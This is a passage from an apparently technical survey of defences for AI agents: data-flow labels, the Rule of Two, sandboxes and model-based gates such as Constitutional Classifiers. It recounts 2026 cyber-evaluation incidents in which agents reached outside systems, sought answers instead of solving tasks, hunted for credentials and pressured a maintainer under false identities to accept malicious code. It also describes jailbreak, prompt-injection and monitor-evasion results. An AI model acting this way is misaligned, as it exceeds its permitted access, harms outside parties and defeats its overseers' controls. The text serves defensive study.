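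Instead of tracking data, a developer can avoid giving an agent certain abilities together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a malicious instruction, fetch the private data and send it out, but an agent that lacks any one of them cannot complete this attack.

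The third, the ability to send data out, is hard to remove because a tool can send data just by loading an image from a web address. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw, and says that vendors usually fixed it by blocking the route through which data could leave. That doesn't protect someone who combines tools from several vendors, since no single vendor controls the combination. Willison also distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

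Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions other than data theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant. If it reads only messages from trusted senders, it can use the inbox and send replies, but it ignores everyone else. If it has no access to private data, it can read messages from anyone and reply to them, but it can't use information about its owner's affairs. It can also read everything if it sends mail only to trusted recipients, which makes it less useful with new contacts, or only after a person approves the draft, which makes it slower.

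The refund agent needs all three properties, because it reads customers' messages, uses order records and moves money. For such agents, Meta requires human approval or another reliable check. A rule-based gate could provide this check for refunds, but the agent's free-text replies would also need some control.

An agent can sometimes change its combination partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts on the open web, then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate externally. The switch has to happen in that order and be one-way, because otherwise an instruction picked up on the web could take effect once the agent had both private data and a way to send it.

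The Rule of Two is easy to apply, but it treats each property as either present or absent, so it can't express that one file is confidential and another isn't. Meta also says that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in a reply.

### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They propose building agents for narrower work and describe six patterns for restricting them. The patterns follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

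| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Reacting to what an action returns | The model may pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted data | Changing the plan in response to the data | Injected text can alter the body of an email that the plan includes |
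| Map-reduce | Isolated models read one document each and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Passing on details that don't fit the restricted answer | A malicious file can get itself classified as an invoice |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and a quarantined one reads untrusted text | Letting the planner read the text it handles | The quarantined model can return false content |
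| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the whole task before the program touches the data | Handling cases that the program doesn't foresee | Untrusted data can still corrupt what the program sends |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Using the customer's wording in the reply | The message still influences the first action |

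FIDES builds on the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Its labels let the planner read trusted results directly, so the planner loses less capability than one that never sees any results.

Most of these patterns protect an honest user from somebody else's text, but context minimisation can also protect a firm from its own customers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a buyer who tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The model first turns his message into a database search for current offers. The software then deletes the message, and the model quotes a price from the search results without the buyer's argument in its context.

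The refund shop could do the same when it explains why it has refused a request. The reply might seem impersonal to a customer with an unusual problem, because the model no longer has her description of it. But the model would be much less likely to promise a refund that the gate will block.

### Gates that keep a record of past actions

Labels describe data, but some limits depend on how much an agent has already done. The refund gate counts earlier refunds on the same order, but a customer with three $200 orders could still receive $600 in a day without reaching the $250 limit for staff approval. To catch this, the gate would need a running total for each customer.

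Constitutional Capability Governance, a prototype gate from August 2026, generalises this approach. It records the current state, including where data came from, what the agent has spent and which privileges it has. For each proposed action, the gate works out the state that would result and allows the action only if that state satisfies a written constitution. For the price file, one relevant fact would be whether people outside the company could read the prices after the action.

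The developer tested the idea on simulated email, remote login, code hosting and payment services, with one inexpensive model proposing the actions. The developer ran four attacks and four similar but legitimate tasks once under each of three arrangements, making 24 runs.

| Arrangement | Attacks that reached the forbidden outcome | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
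| Checks on each call alone | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Checks on accumulated state | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The single-call checks did even worse than the table suggests, because in the one attack that failed against them, the model gave up before the gate had blocked anything. The gate that kept a record blocked all four attacks.

Four attacks can't establish a success rate. Even if they were a random sample, zero successes in four would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 53%, at 95% confidence. They were not random, because the developer wrote both the attacks and the rules, and the attacks didn't adapt to refusals. The pilot is therefore an illustration of how the same model can produce different outcomes when the gate considers past actions. (The full design adds a panel of models that reviews proposals, which this pilot didn't test.)

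### Excessive tainting

Labels that only become stricter eventually restrict almost everything, a problem known as label creep. The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* warns that label creep can make agents unusable unless there are safe, automatic rules for relaxing labels.

Dividing the work among several agents helps somewhat, because tainted data then reaches only some of them. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured the effect in a simulation without a language model. Each main task consisted of 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data. The team counted how many calls ran with a sensitive label, assuming that labels were permanent.

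Routing data through intermediaries increased tainting, since every agent along the way picked up the label. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the share of tainted calls was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than in an ideal network with only the direct links the task needed. Adding agents reduced tainting, and so did giving the sensitive tools to a few specialists. But more agents mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, going from 5 agents to 20 raises the number of links from 10 to 190.

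Even the ideal network didn't eliminate the problem, so a usable system also needs declassification, a controlled way to relax a label. More precise tracking would reduce the need for declassification. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds which messages influenced a model's answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so the new answer inherits fewer labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests labels that record how much information an output contains about its sources, so that a trace of confidential data would count for less than a full copy.

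Declassification can create another opportunity for persuasion. If the buying manager can approve sending the price summary, the supplier can try to convince her. If a language model decides, he can try to influence what it reads. Fixed rules, such as always allowing a yes-or-no answer, leave less room for persuasion, but they apply even when a particular answer is sensitive.

### Missing records

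A label is useful only while the software keeps it with the data. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe an agent that saves a confidential forecast in its memory and uses it in a report three days later. If the labels lasted only for the first session, the gate has no record that the figures were confidential. Bhattarai and Vu describe a similar leak between people, in which an AI assistant learns a researcher's methods, writes them into notes shared by her whole group, and later reveals her unpublished plans to a colleague. Bhattarai and Vu propose labelling memory entries too.

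Cai and colleagues built a tool, NeuroTaint, that reconstructs such connections from an agent's logs. On their own 400 test scenarios, it scored 0.93 on a measure that penalises both missed flows and false alarms, compared with 0.52 for a FIDES-based baseline. The comparison somewhat disadvantages FIDES, which is meant to block risky actions in advance, even if that causes false alarms. NeuroTaint works after the event, so it can help a firm find a leak but can't prevent it.

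A gate that tracks accumulated state has the same weakness. If an employee issues refunds through another system that doesn't update the customer's total, the gate applies the correct rule to a total that is too low. The developer of the August pilot suggests that a missing fact may be the most dangerous failure, because it can make an unsafe action look safe.

### Covert channels

An agent can also reveal information through the actions it chooses. Suppose the buying manager tells the agent to book a meeting room if a confidential offer is below £10,000. Anyone who can see the room calendar then learns something about the offer, even though the agent has shared no confidential text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' behaviour, makes the general point that unsafe behaviour can come from the influence of data as well as from its content.

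The formal guarantee of FIDES, called explicit secrecy, covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the sequence of tool calls, their timing or the size of network messages. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example in which labels follow the data but not the branches of a plan. An observer learns one secret bit from the branch that the agent takes, and ten such bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

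Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but found it too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action once the agent had read something secret. Their compromise seems sensible for a price list, since an attacker would need many bits to reconstruct it. It's less reassuring when the secret is a yes or no, such as whether someone has a particular illness.

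### Use in products by late 2026

Data-flow rules have reached at least one commercial product. Microsoft announced in May 2026 that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, its software for building agents (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*). According to Microsoft's documentation, each piece of content carries integrity and confidentiality labels, which spread automatically through tool calls. It also says the software applies the policies before a sensitive tool runs. Developers still have to make sure the labels and policies suit their tools.

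Such rules are probably still uncommon. Microsoft says most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or a handwritten allowlist, though it has an interest in describing the alternatives as weak. Its advice elsewhere is easier to accept, that developers should assume anything an agent can do for its user could also happen through a model's mistake or a prompt injection.

Meta still prefers conventional software guardrails and human approval for agents that need all three of its properties. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent may take, and tells security teams to verify who the agent is acting for. A company that follows this advice would know that the agent in the first example was working for the buying manager, but it would still need a label on the price file, or a rule about public links,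 to keep the prices from the supplier.

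## Sandboxes and network limits for agents that run code

A rule about refunds works because the refund tool does only one thing. Many agents also have a tool that runs code, and a single call to it can do almost anything the computer allows. Suppose the shop's developer asks a coding agent to fix the website's returns page, and the agent's only tool is a shell, a program that runs text commands. The agent can use the shell to edit and test the page, but also to read the customer database, delete files or send data to another computer.

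### Why a list of permitted commands fails

A rule-based gate can compare the order number and amount in a refund request with the shop's records. But a shell call contains a program, so the gate would have to predict what the program will do. No method can do this for every program, as Bhattarai and Vu concede.

Even if the shop permitted only a few commands, such as the one that tests the returns page, the agent could change what that command does by editing the test files. A test is a program, and the agent writes tests as part of its job.

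NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes the same problem for any check at the tool call. The check can read a command and its arguments, but it can't observe or stop another program that the command starts. Attackers often use a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, therefore wants the operating system to enforce the limits.

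A firm can also avoid the problem by not giving the agent a shell. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) draws on a year of running a web-browsing agent to argue for specialised tools with limits set in code, instead of one agent that can browse anywhere. Leaving out the shell suits the refund agent, which never needs to run code, but not a coding agent, which has to run what it writes to find out whether it works.

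### Limits set by the environment

A program can do calculations on its own, but it needs the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The operating system can check each of these requests as it happens, whichever program makes it. It only has to decide whether this program may open this file or contact this address, without predicting what the code will do. A sandbox is an environment that confines programs in this way. In Anderson's terms, it moves the reference monitor from the tool call to a point that all the agent's code has to pass. A web page that misleads the model doesn't change the rules enforced at that point.

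| Limit | How it works | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound allowlist | Programs can connect only to approved addresses | Data theft, or an outsider taking remote control of the machine |
| Limited file writes | Programs can write only inside the project | Code left where it will later run outside the sandbox |
| Protected configuration files | The agent can't change its own settings, even inside the project | The agent loosening its limits or adding commands that start automatically |
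| Limited file reads | Programs can read only inside the project | Discovery of keys and private documents |
| Process isolation | The same limits cover every program the agent starts | A permitted command starting a program that nothing restrains |
| Separate kernel | The sandbox has its own copy of the operating system's core | A flaw in a shared core giving the agent control of the host machine |
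| Secrets kept outside | The agent's environment holds no lasting credentials | Theft of a key for use elsewhere |
| Regular disposal | The firm clears or rebuilds the sandbox | Old code and secrets building up |

NVIDIA calls the limits on networks, file writes and configuration files mandatory, and recommends its other limits. It based this division on what its red team has seen in practice, so the division doesn't show how much each limit reduces successful attacks.

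Coding agents often read instructions, and sometimes their lists of permitted commands, from configuration files inside the project. An agent that can edit these files can rewrite the rules it works under, and a poisoned file can affect everyone who copies the project. NVIDIA therefore advises that the agent should never change them, even with the developer's approval, and that the developer must make any edits by hand.

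Containers, a common form of sandbox, share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which puts another barrier between the agent's code and the host.

An outbound allowlist limits where an agent can send data, but not what data it sends. The shop's coding agent might need access to the website's code repository and a public registry of software packages. If either accepts uploads, the agent can still send customer records there. NVIDIA also advises firms to restrict the servers that look up web addresses, since a lookup can carry data out. The shop could run an internal copy of the registry so the agent can get packages without a public connection. But the internal copy becomes part of the boundary, and a flaw in it can be as serious as a flaw in the firewall.

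A sandbox also can't control what happens to the agent's work after it leaves. If the shop automatically publishes the new returns page, a harmful line in it reaches customers even if every sandbox limit held. NVIDIA leaves users to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output. Ziv Karliner, head of the security company Pillar Security, writes in SC Media that his researchers presented seven cases of sandbox failure involving popular coding tools. Each failure resulted from how a confined agent interacted with trusted software outside the sandbox. He argues that the boundary has to include every system that acts on the agent's output. His company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the shop's automatic publishing shows why it is reasonable.

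### Three containment failures in 2026

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents they were testing had acted against real people or systems outside the test. All three were running cybersecurity evaluations, in which an agent tries to break into a practice target so that testers can measure its skill. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's agents were working in an environment built by an outside partner. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing models from several developers.

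| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended internet access | No direct access | None | Open |
| What happened | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Seven runs, in four incidents, gained unauthorised access to outside systems | 10 of 122 runs included unsanctioned actions, 19 in all |
| How the organisation found out | It detected suspicious activity six days after the breach of Hugging Face ended | It reviewed old transcripts | A security alert led staff to a run in progress |

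In its technical report, OpenAI describes an environment much like the one in the table of limits. Its agents had a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, and separate controls governed their network access. The boundary did not cover a shared internal service that the agents could use and that had internet access.

OpenAI first moved all such work into virtual machines, blocked outbound traffic and removed the service. Its new design isolates the network independently at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster, so a fault in either layer should not open a route out. High-risk work gets no direct or indirect internet access, except through a cached service for specific workflows. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop programs from changing their own network limits, and is using its models to test the defences regularly.

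Some of the changes concern how staff respond to alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. By OpenAI's account, an alert on 27 June led staff to the evaluation, but the on-call team advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Staff who receive a severe alert should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also building tools to halt whole classes of evaluation at once.

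Anthropic's case involved a simpler fault. A misconfiguration left internet access open in an environment that should have had none, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence and describes its remedies. Evaluations now run without internet access by default, apart from a connection to the model itself, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Testers should verify this setup before every evaluation and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin.

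Anthropic also deployed a classifier for attempts to leave a test environment, which blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reviewed its recent evaluations and found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox. It did find that models had used various configuration errors, though none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Such errors therefore seem fairly easy to make, even for a company that is looking for them.

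Anthropic's problem also lasted much longer. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised the company in a letter because the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic disclosed in a later assessment that it had found an incident from January 2026 only after the start of August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

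AISI had chosen to leave the agents' internet access open. Its *Incident Report* stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems but did not limit what the agents did to other people's. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

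AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The institute is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Its testers will have to justify internet access each time.

These counts don't give a general rate of misbehaviour. Nine of AISI's ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which ran 43 times, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran 35 times. Some later agents also found and reused what an earlier one had left online, so the runs weren't independent. AISI's rate of one in twelve can't be compared directly with Anthropic's first review, which found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs. Many of Anthropic's runs may have had no working connection, and AISI counted failed attempts as well as successes.

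Most information about these incidents comes from the organisations responsible for them. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research helped assess the OpenAI incident, and METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's. Little independent evidence is available yet on how well the remedies work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that by late September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. He also cites a report that companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. That figure doesn't measure how many agents got past a boundary, but it suggests that the August changes did not solve the problem.

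### Did every action pass a check?

None of these agents broke a rule because a user had persuaded it to. They were trying to complete their assigned tasks. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But OpenAI says its agents went against the purpose of their tasks by looking for the answers instead of solving the exercises. The closest thing to persuasion was the messages OpenAI's agents sent one another, which OpenAI lists among the causes.

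The incidents are better evidence about complete mediation. OpenAI's network controls refused direct connections but left an indirect route through the shared service. That service had in effect become part of the reference monitor, but it failed Anderson's requirements because it was general-purpose software and because the agents were able to tamper with it. In Anthropic's case, the check that should have blocked the connection was missing, and the company believes that the incidents would not have happened if isolation had worked as intended. AISI had not tried to mediate its agents' internet traffic.

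So no incident shows a complete and correctly configured boundary failing. This is only limited reassurance, because OpenAI had intended its environment to be isolated and learned of some of the gaps only when its agents used them. Lee and Lee similarly conclude that the agents were limited by the boundary that software could enforce, not the one their operator had intended.

Difficult tasks made the agents more likely to test the boundary. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in OpenAI's evaluation, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Anthropic and AISI now want testers to confirm that a task has a solution before they run it. Ordinary firms can have the same problem. At PocketOS, a coding agent hit a faulty credential and went looking for another. Karliner advises firms to test what an agent does when its task is blocked or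 a tool fails before giving it access to anything sensitive.

Telling a model that it has no internet access does not block that access. Anthropic's prompts wrongly told the models that they had none. The company first thought that this had led the models to mistake real systems for part of the exercise, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later withdrew much of that explanation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, because a false description of the environment can give the model a reason to disregard what it finds.

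In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that an internal research model had stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, but in later reruns the same model usually continued. Newer models do better but aren't reliable. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated correctly, before acting, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do the same to a real target. Either way, the sandbox has to contain the model without relying on it to stop itself.

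### Reduced safeguards and ordinary use

All three organisations had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI ran its agents without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, the system prompts used in its products, or auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but lacked the usual classifiers and monitoring. AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

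These safeguards would probably have made a large difference. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the software and system prompt from its coding product cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its earlier level. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and the classifiers in its coding product's auto mode would have blocked two.

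Customers who use these products are therefore much less likely to see such behaviour than the testers were. But as Lee and Lee point out, these controls only reduce how often it happens. A hundredfold reduction may be enough for a shop that runs its coding agent a few times a day, but it is less likely to be enough for a company that runs millions of agents.

Some of these safeguards also depend on what the model writes. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads transcripts after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A network block doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, so it would have stopped the connection.

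Ordinary deployments can also be weaker than the test environments. NVIDIA notes that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as their user, which on a developer's laptop may include access to private files, stored passwords and the whole internet. Cyber classifiers may not help much, because they are designed to detect hacking, and an agent that deletes a database with a valid key may appear to be doing routine maintenance. The shop's developer can prevent that loss by running the agent in a sandbox that holds a test copy of the database and no key to the real one.

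## Gates that are themselves language models

The refund shop's gate can compare a delivery date with today's date, but it can't check whether the agent's reply promises the customer a refund. There are too many ways to word a promise for a list of forbidden phrases to catch them all. Rules against insulting customers or giving medical advice are hard to enforce for the same reason, because they depend on what a text means. Designers therefore have a language model read the text and decide. Such a gate can apply rules that ordinary code can't, but people may be able to mislead it as they mislead the agent.

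### Four kinds of model gate

| Gate | What it reads | What it can stop | Possible use in the refund shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | A customer's message or a retrieved document | The text, before it reaches the agent | Screening out attempts to override the rules |
| Output classifier | The agent's reply, often while the model is still writing it | The reply, or the rest of it | Catching promises of refunds |
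| Action judge | A proposed tool call, with the task and some of the history | The call | Asking whether the refund fits the complaint |
| Supervising agent | Requests and reports from the agent, often in a long conversation | Anything that needs its approval | Deciding on goodwill payments |

A classifier usually produces a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more honest requests.

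Adding a second model doesn't guarantee much protection. Attackers got past the input filter in Deep and colleagues' test and the model gates in Kang and colleagues' airline tests. Anthropic has put far more work into its model gates and has published the results in some detail.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe gates meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from Claude. The harm lies in the text itself, so these gates check messages and replies instead of tool calls. Anthropic built them as follows:

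1. Staff write a constitution, a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A language model without safety training writes sample questions and answers for every category on the list.
3. Software varies the samples by translating them, rewording them and putting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks.
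4. The team trains an input classifier and an output classifier on these samples, together with a large set of harmless ones.
5. In use, the input classifier screens each message. The output classifier updates its score with every token of the reply and cuts the reply off if the score passes the threshold.

The classifiers learn the constitution's written rules from training samples. If a new danger appears, staff can add it to the constitution and generate new samples, which is quicker than collecting real ones.

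At each token t, the output classifier estimates p_t, the probability that the finished reply will be harmful. A reply gets through only if

max(p₁, p₂, …, p_T) ≤ threshold.

One high score from the classifier is enough to stop an answer. Repeated scoring makes the classifier more likely to catch a long harmful answer, but also more likely to interrupt a harmless one.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could defeat a prototype with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions. No submission got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too high a rate for a commercial product.

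One submission seemed to succeed, but the team found that the classifier had correctly flagged it. A fault in the surrounding software had released up to 128 tokens after the flag.

A second, much more practical version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. Its refusal rate on ordinary conversations was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 5,000. It also required 23.7% more computation.

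The public then had a week to attack a guarded model in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the 339 people who got past at least one of the eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody cleared all eight for five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The task was easier than a real attack because participants had an automatic grader to show when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

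These results don't apply to the shop, because a customer who wants a forbidden refund needs to succeed only once, while Anthropic's standard for a successful attack is much more demanding. Nine of the 113 reports on the prototype contained fairly detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions, and Anthropic still counted the defence as holding, because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and needs one for each of ten independent steps, his chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

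### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing showed that the two classifiers were weak against attackers who broke up a harmful request or disguised the answer, partly because each classifier judged its text in isolation. Disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

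In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the message that prompted it. The exchange classifier was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they looked for a first check that needed less.

They found it in the guarded model's activations, the numbers that the model computes while it writes. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. In an example with Google's Gemma models, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The finished system works in two stages:

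1. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score stays low, nothing else happens.
2. If the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier examines the exchange. The system blocks the exchange if a combined score is too high:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it only passes flagged exchanges on to the next stage. In the tests below, an attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

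| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is beyond doubt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

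The gain in resistance is less certain. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about four serious vulnerabilities, so finding one is encouraging but could be luck. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the prizes and questions changed between rounds.

According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. In the prize programme, nobody had found an attack on that system that answered all eight questions in comparable detail. Results from a prize programme may therefore be weak evidence of what well-equipped specialists could do. Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak of the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing.

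The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month in which the classifiers scored live traffic without blocking anything. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from its original classifiers, comparing it with the 0.38% from the 2025 sample, which may have been partly noise. Against the previous generation in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less. One refusal in 2,000 requests is still very low, but the rate may be higher for scientists, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

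### Classifiers in current products

For its more tightly protected models, Anthropic combines classifiers with later review of transcripts, access controls, rewards for reported flaws and rapid response, according to its risk report from early 2026. Anthropic says in a May 2025 report that it exempts some users from the classifiers after checking their organisation and its security. Someone who stole those users' credentials could presumably use the exemption too, and the company pays outside firms to watch for leaks.

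Claude Fable 5's system card, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, describes a safeguard against using the model to develop advanced language models. Requests that trigger it fall back to an Opus model, so a user who triggers it by mistake may still get a useful answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* announced Fable 5's return to general use on 1 July 2026, after the US government lifted export controls on it.

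Anthropic at first hid this safeguard from users. Fortune (2026) reports that the company later apologised, made it visible, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. We therefore can't assume that the 0.05% rate is typical of every classifier Anthropic runs.

### The forgeability theorem

No amount of testing can turn a learned gate into a guarantee, according to Bhattarai and Vu. Their theorem is about separating commands from data, such as the shop's instructions from the text of a delivery note. It has two conditions:

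- Trusted instructions and untrusted text reach the model in one stream.
- The system tells them apart only by their content and the model's own computation, without a label that a trusted component has verified.

Bhattarai and Vu conclude that an attacker can write text that the model has a nonzero probability of treating as a trusted instruction. They extend this conclusion to any learned filter or guardian that reads the same stream.

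Their proof sketch is that a learned separator judges by content and the attacker controls content, so the attacker can write something the separator misclassifies. But the last step assumes that such a text exists, which is what the sketch needs to prove. For example, a filter that treated every text as data would never mistake an attacker's text for instructions, though it would also ignore the shop's own instructions.

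The argument works better if we add the premise that the system accepts an instruction purely because of its wording. An attacker who sends the same words will then get the same result. Real models also respond to where a text appears in the stream, which the attacker may not control. Bhattarai and Vu answer that attackers can imitate or override such cues with persuasive text. There is good evidence of this for existing models, but the sketch doesn't prove it for all possible ones.

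The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because "above zero" includes very small probabilities. A gate that gives way in one attempt out of ten satisfies the theorem, and so does one that gives way in one out of a billion. An attacker needs about 30 independent attempts for a 95% chance of success against the first, and about three billion against the second. The theorem doesn't show how hard it is to find a text that works, which is what a shop with £60 refunds at stake most needs to know.

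Bhattarai and Vu claim only that learned defences can't provide deterministic authorisation. That is a serious objection for a system where one successful attack could be a disaster.

The theorem applies to some model gates more than others. Constitutional Classifiers mostly judge whether content is dangerous, whoever wrote it, so an attacker gains little by forging its origin. They can still misjudge the content, as the public demonstration showed. A judge that must decide whether a manager really approved a refund is much more vulnerable to forgery if the evidence of approval comes from the conversation. The approval, like the customer's role, should come from the shop's records.

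### When the attacker adapts

Researchers can measure how hard it is to find a successful attack only if the attacker is free to respond to the defence. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven published defences, which included prompts, filters and specially trained models. For each defence, they took the most successful attack of each type. With a small Qwen model as the agent, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the adaptive ones, which an automated attacker revised after seeing what the agent did, succeeded 41.8% of the time. With a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

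Some of this gap may come from the choice of test cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks, which are resource-intensive, ran on 40 selected because they were vulnerable. Running both types on the same 40 would have been a fairer comparison. Even so, adaptive attacks succeeded up to half the time against defences that had looked strong in the fixed test.

He and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to these defences checking whether a text resembles a known attack. An attacker can change how a text looks and keep its purpose. They trained their own model to check whether its next action follows from the user's request. Six kinds of adaptive attack then each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. The idea is also promising for action judges, although its developers ran the tests and the models were small. It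 would do little for the refund shop, where the user's request may itself be the attack.

A gate that judges actions can still fail if it lacks the relevant facts. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested web-browsing agents protected by prompts, content detectors or a guard that checks each proposed action. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise a deceptive page. Attacks reached their final goal about 92% of the time, averaged over 21 combinations of agent type and defence.

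That average includes defences that only change the prompt, so it isn't the failure rate of model gates alone. The attacker also received the defences' explanations or full responses, which a real service could withhold. Some of the defences received only screenshots, and the harmful destination didn't appear in them. Code that compares the destination with a list of approved sites would not depend on how the page looks.

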